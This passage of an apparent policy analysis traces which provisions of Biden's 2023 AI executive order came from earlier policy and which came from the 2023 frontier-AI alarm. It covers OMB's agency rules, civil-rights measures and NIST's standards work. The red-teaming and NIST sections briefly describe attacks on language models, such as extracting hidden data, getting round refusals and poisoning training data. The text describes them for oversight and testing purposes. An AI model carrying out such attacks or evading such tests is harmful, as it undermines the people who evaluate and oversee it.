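- Once the system was running, the agency had to train its operators, watch for declining performance and carry out a human review at least once a year.
- It had to tell people about the AI, notify anyone who suffered an adverse decision because of it, and give them a way to appeal to a human being where practicable.
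- It had to let people choose a human alternative, again where practicable. At a checkpoint, that would mean an officer comparing the traveller's face with the photograph on an identity document.

If the agency had not done all this by 1 December 2024, it had to stop using the system until it complied. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would make people less safe overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". After commenters objected that this gave the officers too much discretion, OMB required them to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. National security systems were exempt altogether, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices.

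Fear of catastrophe explains very little of M-24-10, the memo that OMB replaced in 2025. The dangers it addresses are false matches, biased software and decisions that nobody can appeal, all of which an official in 2020 would have recognised. Dual-use foundation models, the order's category for the most dangerous systems, come up mainly in the memo's advice on procurement, where OMB encouraged agencies to ask vendors for red-teaming results and to consider the models' energy use.

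### Would the memo have appeared without ChatGPT?

One could still argue that the surge of alarm deserves the credit, because OMB had ignored its legal duty throughout 2022 and might otherwise have continued to do so.

There is good evidence for that view. The Act set no penalty for missing the deadline, and as late as November 2023, OMB could not tell GAO when it would finish the work the Act required. Agencies had also largely disregarded an earlier OMB memo, M-21-06 of November 2020, which asked them how they planned to regulate AI in the private sector. The Center for American Progress names the health department as the notable exception. But GAO found that two of the six agencies that reported having the power to regulate AI, the health and justice departments, had produced plans.

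The timing of the first public promise also points to the surge. On 4 May 2023 the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* that OMB would publish draft guidance that summer. According to Nextgov's *OMB preps guidance on AI in government* (2023), the announcement came as Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House wanted to show it was acting on AI, and the overdue memo gave it a way to do so, as Kingdon's model would predict. However, OMB may have started drafting the memo before the public announcement.

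Compliance improved sharply after Biden set his own deadlines. In a follow-up audit, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO checked 13 of the order's requirements on managing AI and hiring staff, and found that the responsible offices, including OMB, had fully met all of them by June 2024.

But some of the pressure on OMB had nothing to do with chatbots. In the December 2022 law, Congress referred to the memo as guidance still "required", tied a new procurement task to it, and told OMB to brief congressional committees every quarter until that task was done. GAO was probably already looking into the matter, since the list of requirements it examined dates from April 2022. The draft promised for the summer of 2023 did not appear until November, so the surge alone was not enough to keep OMB on schedule.

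Without the alarm of 2023, OMB would most likely have issued its memo later and asked less of agencies. The 2020 Act required OMB to recommend approaches and identify best practices, so advice alone would have satisfied it. No law required OMB to order agencies to switch off systems that failed a list of checks. When a commenter questioned whether OMB had the power to do so, it cited the 2020 Act, its long-standing authority over federal information technology, and a clause in the 2022 law that lets its director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use. Those powers may well be sufficient.

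So the surge probably determined when the memo appeared, and it may have helped make the safeguards compulsory, though the evidence for the second claim is thin. The May 2023 announcement already promised "specific policies" centred on rights and safety, but the White House had published the Blueprint seven months earlier, and officials could have wanted to give it force even without the surge.

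## Civil rights, equity and consumer protection

Sections 7, 8 and 9 of the order cover discrimination, consumer protection and privacy. Very little in them depends on the technology behind the alarm of 2023. They mention generative AI once, in a list of topics for a health department plan, and never mention dual-use foundation models. Most of their content comes from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Biden's orders on racial equity and policing, and agency projects that the White House announced eight weeks before ChatGPT's release.

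### How the Blueprint came about

OSTP began the work on 8 October 2021 with an inquiry into facial recognition and other biometric tools (PBS, *White House proposes tech 'bill of rights'*, 2021). The office's director and a deputy director made the case for a bill of rights in Wired. Their article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021), gave examples of harm such as wrongful arrests after false face matches, hiring tools that reject qualified women, and medical software that understates kidney disease in Black patients. It also suggested ways to enforce the new rights, such as having the government refuse to buy products that violated them or require its contractors to respect them.

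A year of consultation followed. According to the White House's *Listening to the American People*, OSTP received 130 responses to a request for information on biometrics and held two listening sessions that drew about 300 people. It also co-hosted six panels, on consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and healthcare. Every topic except democratic values has a clear counterpart in section 7 or 8 of the 2023 order. The head of the Labor Department office that polices discrimination by federal contractors chaired the equal opportunity panel, and two years later Biden asked her department for guidance on such discrimination.

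The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared to withdraw it or not release it at all.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: they should use representative data and test for unjustified differences between groups.
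- Data privacy: they should collect only the data they strictly need and ask permission to use it.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a decision about them.
- Human alternatives: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix mistakes.

The Blueprint was not binding. In a legal disclaimer, OSTP called it a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The principles did not limit any lawful activity by police or intelligence agencies, and OSTP accepted that some might not suit certain government work. For agencies' own AI, OSTP pointed to existing safeguards, including Trump's 2020 order.

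### The equity orders, and a hard case

Biden signed Executive Order 13985, on racial equity, on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. It directed the whole federal government to advance equity for communities it had long underserved. He followed it on 16 February 2023 with *Executive Order 14091* (2023), which required major agencies to have an "equity team" within 30 days and to submit a plan every year from September 2023.

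Section 4(b) of the second order, a single sentence, required agencies to design, develop, acquire and use AI and automated systems in a way that advanced equity, as far as the law allowed. Under section 8, they had to consider ways to consult their civil rights offices on such systems and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. In the AI order, Biden made each agency's new chief AI officer responsible for carrying out section 4(b).

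Order 14091 is hard to classify because Biden signed it 78 days after ChatGPT's release. By date, anything the AI order took from it came from the period of the surge, but its content was the next step in a two-year-old programme. Washington Technology's *Biden's equity executive order includes data, AI provisions* (2023) and Data & Society's *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* (2023) presented it at the time as a sequel to the first-day order. Biden wrote that he was continuing "the work begun with Executive Order 13985".

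That alone doesn't prove the AI clauses were old, since Biden could have added them to an old programme in response to ChatGPT. The definition of algorithmic discrimination is better evidence. The White House took it almost word for word from the Blueprint, doing little more than putting "actual or perceived" before the list of protected traits and adding limited English proficiency to the list. A borrowed definition is usually weak evidence, but this one describes the problem the clauses address, and the same White House had written it four months earlier.

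Officials had also linked AI to the equity programme before ChatGPT's release. When OSTP released the Blueprint, Biden's domestic policy adviser, Susan Rice, said the Blueprint and accompanying agency actions delivered on the president's "day one promise" to advance equity. Order 14091 does not mention chatbots or generated content.

In February 2023, Biden's order 14091 required agencies to act where the Blueprint had only recommended it. He may have imposed this duty sooner because AI was in the news, but nothing in the text shows that. The order's AI clauses are best classed as inherited, though the evidence is stronger for their content than for the decision to make them mandatory. A draft from before December 2022 would settle the question.

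### Section 7: police, courts and benefits

Section 7.1 of the AI order, on criminal justice, relies on Executive Order 14074, Biden's policing order of 25 May 2022. Section 13 of that order, as reproduced by the American Presidency Project, gave the attorney general until 21 November 2022 to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study police use of facial recognition and predictive algorithms. The Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and OSTP had until 25 November 2023 to publish best practices and recommend guidelines for police forces.

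Biden signed the AI order less than four weeks before that second deadline. In it, he gave the Justice Department another year to write a broader report and told it to address the concerns listed in section 13 of the policing order. The new report had to cover sentencing, parole, bail, prisons and forensic analysis as well as police surveillance and crime prediction. Three instructions also cite the policing order, on hiring and training technical staff in law enforcement and on investigating abuses by officers.

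The older report was late. The Justice and Homeland Security departments were still collecting comments in January 2024, when the Policing Project (2024), a centre at New York University, sent its own. The departments published the report that December, according to Biometric Update's *Will change in the White House sound a different tune*.

The policing part of section 7.1 clearly predates the alarm of 2023. The extension to courts and prisons is harder to classify. OSTP's panel on criminal justice had already discussed pretrial risk scores and prison communication tools, so the concern was not new, though a discussion is weaker precedent than a policy. No document connects the extension to anything that happened in 2023, and it looks like ordinary growth of an existing project.

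Section 7.2, on government benefits, follows order 14091 even more closely. In February, Biden told agencies to consider ways of consulting their civil rights offices on "the design, development, acquisition, and use" of AI. He used the same phrase in October, and again told agencies to work with community and civil rights organisations. The later version is narrower in that it covers government programmes and benefits but leaves out agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers.

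The rest of section 7.2 contains two new tasks. The health and agriculture departments had 180 days to advise states on using algorithms to decide who gets benefits. Their advice had to cover appeals to a human reviewer and whether the systems treated people fairly, and the health department's plan also had to promote telling recipients that such a system was in use. OSTP's panellists on social welfare had made similar suggestions, and two of the Blueprint's principles cover many of the same points. The ideas therefore predate 2023, though the instruction to these two departments seems to date from that year.

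### What agencies were already doing

OSTP released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022 with a list of agency actions. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) is the best single document for dating sections 7.3 and 8, because the cut-off falls only eight weeks later.

| Subject | Done or promised by October 2022 | Provision in the AI order |
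|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Guidance on hiring algorithms and disabled applicants, issued in May 2022 | Guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors, within 365 days |
| Lending | Confirmation that lenders must explain refusals, even when a complex algorithm is involved | Regulators "encouraged" to consider requiring bias checks on lending models |
| Home valuation | A planned rule with an anti-discrimination standard for automated valuations | Regulators "encouraged" to consider requiring checks that minimise bias |
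| Tenant screening | A promise of guidance, with no date | Additional guidance, within 180 days |
| Healthcare | A proposed ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms, and a review of the evidence due by late 2022 | Steps to help health providers understand and obey anti-discrimination law |
| Schools | Recommendations on AI in teaching, due by early 2023 | A "toolkit" for carrying out the Education Department's recommendations, within 365 days |

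Tenant screening is the closest match. In 2022, the housing department promised guidance on the use of screening algorithms "in ways that may violate the Fair Housing Act". Biden used the same nine words in section 7.3(c) when he told the department to issue guidance. He added a deadline, other relevant laws and a second topic, online advertising for housing and credit. Such specific wording is very unlikely to recur by chance, so it is nearly conclusive evidence that the screening provision came from the 2022 promise.

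The hiring guidance of May 2022 came from the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination. Biden asked a different department for guidance addressed to a different group, federal contractors, so his instruction extended the older work without repeating it. (The commission and the Labor Department have since withdrawn guidance on AI and discrimination, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).)

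Some of section 8 has no counterpart on the 2022 list. The health department had to set up an AI task force and a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, and to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. That strategy had to take account of risks identified under section 4, the safety section. This minor requirement is the only explicit link between sections 7 to 9 and the order's provisions on catastrophic dangers. The error programme was to record harm to patients, including harm from bias, a concern of Lander and Nelson's in 2021.

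In transport, Biden mostly put new questions to existing bodies, such as the Transportation Department's council on emerging technology and its advisory committees on aviation and road systems. He also encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to act against robocalls that use AI, a measure that fits better with the worries about new products such as voice cloning.

### Privacy

Section 9 is harder to trace. Biden told OMB to examine the personal data that agencies buy and to ask the public how to improve agencies' privacy assessments under the E-Government Act of 2002. He told the National Science Foundation to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while revealing less about individuals, and to use the results of a prize contest the United States had run with Britain.

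The concern about purchased data had little to do with chatbots. Keegan and other journalists at The Markup, who annotated the White House's summary of the order, pointed to an official investigation of the Department of Homeland Security, which found that the Secret Service and the department's border and immigration agencies had acted illegally when they bought such data. Biden had also called for privacy legislation in his March 2022 State of the Union address. In section 9, he wrote only of privacy risks "potentially exacerbated by AI".

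This suggests that the section's aims were old. But the evidence that the section itself was inherited is moderate at best, because the other promises made before the cut-off match its instructions less closely than the one on tenant screening does.

### The campaign to make the Blueprint binding

Outside groups spent much of 2023 trying to make the Blueprint binding. In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Center for American Progress called for an immediate executive order to implement it. On 25 April, five months after ChatGPT's release, Axios reported the demand in *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023).

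In July, the White House announced that it was preparing an order on AI. Less than two weeks later, on 3 August, the Center for American Progress (2023) sent Biden and Harris a letter from nine groups. The groups argued that agencies should not use an AI system unless somebody had shown it to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory. They also proposed a White House council on AI, which Biden later created.

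Four days later, the research group Upturn and four allies asked for more in *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). It called on agencies to look for ways to make private companies test their systems for discrimination and search for fairer alternatives. The call to search for alternatives rests on a finding known as model multiplicity, which is that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but treat groups differently. A company that looks for these alternatives may therefore be able to reduce discrimination without losing accuracy. Upturn also wanted a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division that could test systems itself, much as federal investigators pose as tenants to catch landlords who discriminate.

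The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed the campaign. Tom Quaadman, a Chamber executive, said that mandating the Blueprint would make the United States less competitive and that the administration had written it "without adequate stakeholder involvement" (*U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness*, 2023). The White House lists Quaadman's department among the respondents to the 2021 request on biometrics, though the Blueprint also covered other subjects.

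On 5 September, the Center for American Progress (2023) sent the White House the largest letter, a list of five demands signed by more than 60 organisations, including the NAACP and the American Federation of Teachers. On 11 October, 16 Democratic members of Congress made a similar request. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023), described the arrest that February of a Black woman, eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched her to a robbery and carjacking.

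| Demand of 5 September | What Biden did |
|---|---|
| Make the Blueprint a requirement for all AI used by agencies, contractors and grantees | Ordered minimum practices, partly derived from it, for agencies' AI that affects rights or safety; asked OMB for recommendations on applying them to purchased AI |
| Exempt no part of government | Left national security systems out |
| Agencies' plans within 90 days, full implementation within a year | Gave OMB 150 days to write the rules; OMB gave agencies until December 2024 |
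| Tell agencies to pursue new regulations | Asked mainly for guidance and reports; encouraged independent regulators to consider rules |
| Adopt standards limiting the data agencies collect, and support a privacy law | Ordered a review of purchased data; called on Congress to pass a privacy law |

The groups had warned that putting the Blueprint into OMB's guidance would not be enough, but that was largely what the order did. They gained binding rules for much of the government's own AI but very little that bound private companies. Upturn had demanded testing by companies, but the order only suggested that two regulators consider requiring it of the lenders and housing finance firms they supervise. Instead of creating a new office, the order told the Civil Rights Division to hold a meeting of federal civil rights officials within 90 days.

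Campaigners were still fairly pleased. *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023), from the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, thanked the administration for including "key principles" of the Blueprint and called for further action on children's privacy, workers' rights and facial recognition. The president of consumer group Public Citizen called the order a vital step but "only a first step", according to Progressive Hub's *Only a First Step*.

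### Did the surge help or hurt this agenda?

The alarm of 2023 may have helped advance the civil rights agenda, and the timing supports this reading. CSET's *Summer of AI Action* records that the White House announced the OMB guidance on 4 May 2023, the day Harris met the heads of four AI companies. Campaigners saw the opportunity. Center for American Progress' *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* predicted that much of the meeting would probably focus on the Blueprint, though this may have been more a hope than an expectation. The September letter also gave "the acceleration of generative AI" as a reason to act now.

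The October 2022 list weakens this argument, because in it the White House had already promised new policies across agencies for "using and buying AI products", based on effective ways to prevent bias. Some guidance was therefore likely even without ChatGPT. In its *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights likewise treated the OMB memo as a continuation of the Blueprint, order 14091 and other earlier measures. The surge probably made the guidance come sooner and gave it a more prominent place.

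On the other reading, fear of future catastrophe drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The August letter urged Biden to focus the order on "current and potential harms" to rights, jobs and services, and the members of Congress asked for "near-term safeguards". The day after the signing, Jacobs and Markey led 19 colleagues in asking Harris to promote civil rights at Britain's AI Safety Summit, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs, Sen. Ed Markey Urge VP Kamala Harris* (2023). They may have feared that the summit would neglect the subject. But advocates press their case even when their cause is not being neglected, and their letter to Harris also praised the administration's record.

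The difference in legal force seems to be better evidence of diversion. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government, while landlords and lenders faced no new duty under the order itself. But this difference may reflect the president's powers more than Biden's priorities. A statute let him demand information from developers, but requiring companies in general to test for discrimination would probably have needed new regulations or an act of Congress.

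The surge doesn't appear to have displaced this agenda. The order covers hiring, lending, housing, healthcare and schools, as promised in October 2022, and sets deadlines for several of them that they had previously lacked. The surge may still have diverted some effort, since the order's text doesn't show how much time senior officials spent on each subject. On the available evidence, the surge helped the agenda inside the government, where Biden could give orders, but made little difference to what he could require of private companies.

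## NIST's risk framework and the testing of AI models

NIST writes voluntary guidance and could not compel private companies either. Biden gave it most of the tasks in section 4.1 of the order, which covers standards for safe and secure AI. Some continued work on the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered almost three years earlier. Others concerned dangers that Congress had not mentioned when it ordered the framework, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon.

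### The framework Congress ordered

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The act gave NIST two years to work with companies and other agencies on a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI (15 U.S.C. § 278h-1). The framework had to offer methods for developing AI, assessing it and reducing its risks, and to define terms such as safety, bias and explainability. It could not require anyone to use a particular product.

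NIST began work on its AI risk framework by asking the public for information in July 2021 (NIST 2021). According to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST held a workshop in October 2021, released a concept paper in December and published a first draft on 17 March 2022. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), followed on 18 August. NIST took comments on it until 29 September, scheduled another workshop for October and planned to publish the final version in January 2023.

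NIST finished all the scheduled rounds of public comment before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks after the two-year deadline.

The final version of the framework advises that where "catastrophic risks are present", organisations should safely stop developing and deploying an AI system until they can manage those risks. The August 2022 draft has almost the same sentence, so a mention of catastrophe is not enough to date a policy to the alarm of 2023. NIST gave no examples of such a catastrophe in that passage, and it left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

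A table in the draft also gives direct evidence of continuity with the Trump administration. It matches NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the principles in Trump's order of December 2020, and to international and European lists. Most of these characteristics appear in the final version with small changes of wording. NIST kept "privacy-enhanced" even though a reviewer at the consultancy Avanade had objected that it sounded "like a marketing slogan".

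### Govern, map, measure, manage

The framework divides risk management into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes in detail. Suppose a hospital is considering software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

Under "govern", the hospital decides who is responsible for the software, how much risk to tolerate and how to retire the system safely. Under "map", it works out what the software is for, which patients it will affect, the limits of its knowledge and how staff will oversee it. The hospital should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

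"Measure" covers testing. The hospital would try the software in conditions like those on its wards, compare error rates between groups of patients, and involve people who had not built it. Under "manage", the hospital would act on the results, perhaps by having a nurse confirm each alert or switching the software off. NIST says the functions are not a checklist and expects organisations to repeat them as systems and circumstances change.

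This approach works best when a system has a known purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and the company that trains it may never learn about most of them. NIST acknowledged in the framework that the developer of a pre-trained model may see its risks differently from an organisation that uses it, but offered no specific tests for general-purpose models.

Congress did not require anyone to use the framework either. Representative Ted Lieu later tried to require federal agencies to use it through a bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

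### The generative AI companion

Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST had already planned to publish "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular technology or use, and the August 2022 draft has a chapter on them. On 22 June 2023, four months before the order, NIST announced a working group of volunteers to help write a profile for generative AI.

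Work on the profile therefore began after the surge had started but before the order. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, called the group timely because of the "unprecedented speed, scale and potential impact of generative AI". She was speaking about this project, months before Biden signed the order, so her remark is good evidence of why it began. The verdict is "extended", with strong evidence that the framework is older and that the spread of new products prompted the addition.

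The result was a document called AI 600-1. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, it lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions developers can take against them. The risks include invented facts, hate speech and easier cyberattacks.

NIST's list of risks also reflected fear of catastrophe. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted that the draft had a category for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the final version, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST widened the heading from "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The category comes first only because the list is alphabetical.

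### The secure-software companion

In section 4.1(a)(i)(B), Biden asked NIST for a companion to another of its documents, the Secure Software Development Framework of February 2022. This time the companion was to cover dual-use foundation models as well as generative AI.

The companion, SP 800-218A, mostly concerns attacks on models. According to Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024), it addresses malicious training data that can damage a generative system's performance. NIST recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering.

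Congress had raised much the same concern in 2020, when it authorised NIST to work on the security of training data and on AI's ability to withstand "adversarial attacks". This part of the order again counts as "extended". The evidence for the older policy is strong, but little besides the mention of dual-use models connects the addition to fear of catastrophe, since developers of any widely used model would have needed the same advice.

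### The framework and critical infrastructure

Section 4.3 applied the framework to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and banks. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate it, "as appropriate", into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators. The national security adviser and OMB's director then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making the guidelines, or parts of them, compulsory.

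That was a considerable change for a document that Congress had described as voluntary. The department published its guidelines in April 2024 and organised them around the framework's four functions. If it had finished exactly on time, the deadline for steps towards compulsory rules would have fallen on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump revoked the order, so agencies would have had very little time to complete any regulations.

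Other instructions in section 4.3(a) followed established practice in infrastructure protection. Agencies had to assess each year whether AI was making infrastructure more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The Treasury had to publish advice for financial institutions on AI-specific cybersecurity risks. Biden relied on a 2002 law to have Homeland Security set up an advisory board of AI experts.

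Section 4.3(b) required the Defense and Homeland Security departments each to run a pilot project using AI, "such as large-language models", to find and fix flaws in government software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held a contest in 2016 for automated systems that could do this, so only the use of large language models was new.

"Extended" fits section 4.3 as a whole. There is strong evidence for the older policies but only moderate evidence that the worries of 2023 explain the additions, because officials had worried about attacks on power grids and banks for decades and the text does not show whether the drafters mainly had frontier models in mind. The move towards compulsory guidelines is the hardest addition to explain without the worries of 2023.

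### Testing what a model could do

Section 4.1(a)(i)(C) required NIST to launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI's capabilities. The initiative was to focus on capabilities "through which AI could cause harm", such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Similar language in the 2020 Act allows NIST to support "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks" for accuracy, transparency and safety assurance, but does not require it to. The Act's benchmarks concern whether a system is trustworthy, such as how often a hospital's software misses a case of sepsis.

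A test of dangerous capabilities measures what a model would enable its user to do. Greater accuracy and reliability can make a model more dangerous, for example when it answers questions about growing a pathogen. NIST's framework advises organisations to anticipate uses beyond the intended one, but it does not single out biological weapons or automated hacking as things to test for.

The clause is best classed as frontier-driven. Its two examples closely match dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the nearest predecessor is too general to explain them. The evidence is fairly strong, but finding a NIST plan from before December 2022 for testing dangerous capabilities would change this classification.

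Section 4.1(b) gave the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, 270 days to plan its own tools for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model could produce output that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. Biden also told the department to develop "guardrails" for models to reduce these risks.

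The order required tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, so its drafters were thinking about models that did not yet exist. It also restricted the work to guarding against the threats, presumably because a good test of whether AI can help design a weapon might reveal something about how to build one.

The department had long had expertise in nuclear weapons, and Biden told it to use "existing solutions" where possible. But section 278h-1 never mentions weapons, and expertise in nuclear weapons is not a programme for testing AI. The text leaves almost no doubt about the provision's purpose, which is strong evidence that concern about frontier AI drove it.

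### Where red-teaming came from

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. During the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, and organisations now hire people to break into their systems and report how they did it.

AI companies had taken up red-teaming before ChatGPT's release. In August 2022 Anthropic published almost 39,000 attempts by people to provoke its language models into giving harmful answers. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model, partly to see whether it would help with dangerous chemistry.

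The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people attacked models from eight companies in timed sessions. They tried, for instance, to extract a hidden credit card number or make a model produce false or biased statements. NIST had said in June that its new working group would support the agency's participation in the conference's AI Village, which hosted the exercise.

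The DEF CON exercise shows that interest in red-teaming during 2023 did not always come from fear of catastrophe. When the White House promoted the exercise in May, it said the results would show how well the models followed the Blueprint and NIST's framework. Most of the faults that participants looked for would have been familiar when those two documents were written.

### What changed under the order

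Section 4.1(a)(ii) required NIST to write guidelines enabling developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", to carry out red-teaming tests. The guidelines did not have to cover AI used in national security systems. A company that had tested its chatbot mainly for embarrassing answers now had a reason to test for the more serious dangers listed in the order's definition of dual-use models, such as help with weapons.

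NIST could only recommend a testing method, but developers of the largest models had to report how their models performed in tests based on its guidance.

Writing such guidance was difficult partly because experts did not agree on what red-teaming was. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. The two can produce very different reports. One team might stop after finding a way round a model's refusal to discuss toxins, while another might measure whether the answers would help a novice, which reveals much more about the danger.

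In the 2020 Act, Congress had already addressed attacks that use inputs to make an AI system fail, such as poisoned data that teaches a car to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In 2023, the order's drafters were worried about people using a model that works well to cause harm.

NIST's Playbook, an online guide to the framework, suggests red-team exercises for testing a system under stress, according to a copy on myctrl.tools. The copy does not show when NIST added this advice, and NIST planned to revise the Playbook about twice a year. If the advice predates ChatGPT, the order's general instruction on red-teaming would count as "extended". Its focus on dual-use models would still be new, and the text provides strong evidence for classifying that part as "frontier-driven".

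Section 4.1(a)(ii)(B) also required NIST to help make testing environments available, working with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. An August 2022 law had already authorised NIST to set up "testbeds" for finding weaknesses that could lead to failures or attacks. Another section of the same law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, directed NIST to "continue" supporting standards for safe and trustworthy AI. The clause is therefore best classed as "inherited", though the evidence is only moderate because the law permitted testbeds without requiring them.

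### What NIST had delivered by January 2025

Most of NIST's tasks had a 270-day deadline, which fell on 26 July 2024. It published its main results that day.

| Result | Clause of section 4.1(a) | Status on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1, the generative AI profile | (i)(A) | Final since 26 July 2024 |
| SP 800-218A, on secure software development | (i)(B) | Final since 26 July 2024 |
| Dioptra, free software for testing how attacks degrade a model | (ii)(B) | Available since 26 July 2024 |
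| AI 800-1, on misuse of dual-use foundation models | (ii) and (ii)(A) | Second draft, open for comment |

The documents closest to earlier work were final, and the newest was still a draft. This fits the verdicts but is weak evidence for them, because measuring dangerous capabilities was a newer and less mature science than software security, and a document on it would have needed more time whatever had prompted it.

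NIST's AI 800-1 set out seven approaches for developers who wanted to prevent misuse of their models. It covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also sexual images of children and fake intimate images of adults. So even the document most concerned with frontier risk dealt partly with harms from ordinary generative AI products.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) cites both the 2020 Act and section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order in its notes. The Act gave NIST the power to write such guidance, but the subject came from the order. The notes quote the order's instruction on dual-use models in full, and the document's title closely follows it.

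The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025. It added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, according to NIST's notice in the Federal Register. NIST (2025) invited comments until 15 March, but Trump revoked the order five days after the draft came out.

### An institute the order did not mention

The AI Safety Institute, which produced AI 800-1, does not appear in the order. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing. On 2 November NIST invited organisations to join a consortium to support the institute's work, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's leaders on 7 February 2024.

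In AI 600-1, NIST wrote that it had set up the institute and consortium "to continue the efforts set in motion by the E.O." The consortium's working groups were to help with several of the order's tasks. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), these included the generative AI profile, guidelines for measuring capabilities, labels for synthetic content and guidelines for red-teaming.

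The 2020 Act allows NIST to support "institutes" working on standards for trustworthy AI. These are research institutes, mostly at universities, in a programme that the National Science Foundation leads. The Act did not create a government body to test companies' newest models.

On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December.

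The order did not create the US AI Safety Institute, but the institute became the main place where the government acted on the order's concern with dangerous capabilities. Its work on testing models before release suggests that frontier risk was the most likely reason for creating it, although its consortium also dealt with ordinary generative AI products.

### The national security memorandum

In section 4.8 of the order, Biden gave White House officials 270 days to prepare a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum had to guide how the military and intelligence agencies continued to adopt AI, and address how adversaries used it.

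The Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but a single presidential memorandum for all the agencies involved was new. Section 4.8 is best classed as "extended", though the evidence that the alarm of 2023 explains the addition is only moderate. Officials could have wanted common rules simply because military and intelligence agencies were using more AI.

Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary tests of frontier models, a role that was not in section 4.8. The institute had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two models before their release. The tests were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts autonomously. The Energy Department took the lead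 on nuclear and radiological risks.

The order had mostly called for guidance and tools. The memorandum made testing frontier models a continuing government task, though companies could still refuse to take part.

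## How frontier risk entered the drafting in 2023

Some of the order's wording on dangerous models came from promises that AI companies had made to the White House three months earlier. The White House also took advice from RAND, a research institute whose president had worked at the White House until 2022 and was already worried about AI and weapons. Outsiders cannot tell who wrote a particular clause without seeing the White House's drafts, but the timing rules out some of the simpler explanations.

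### Warnings and meetings, March to June

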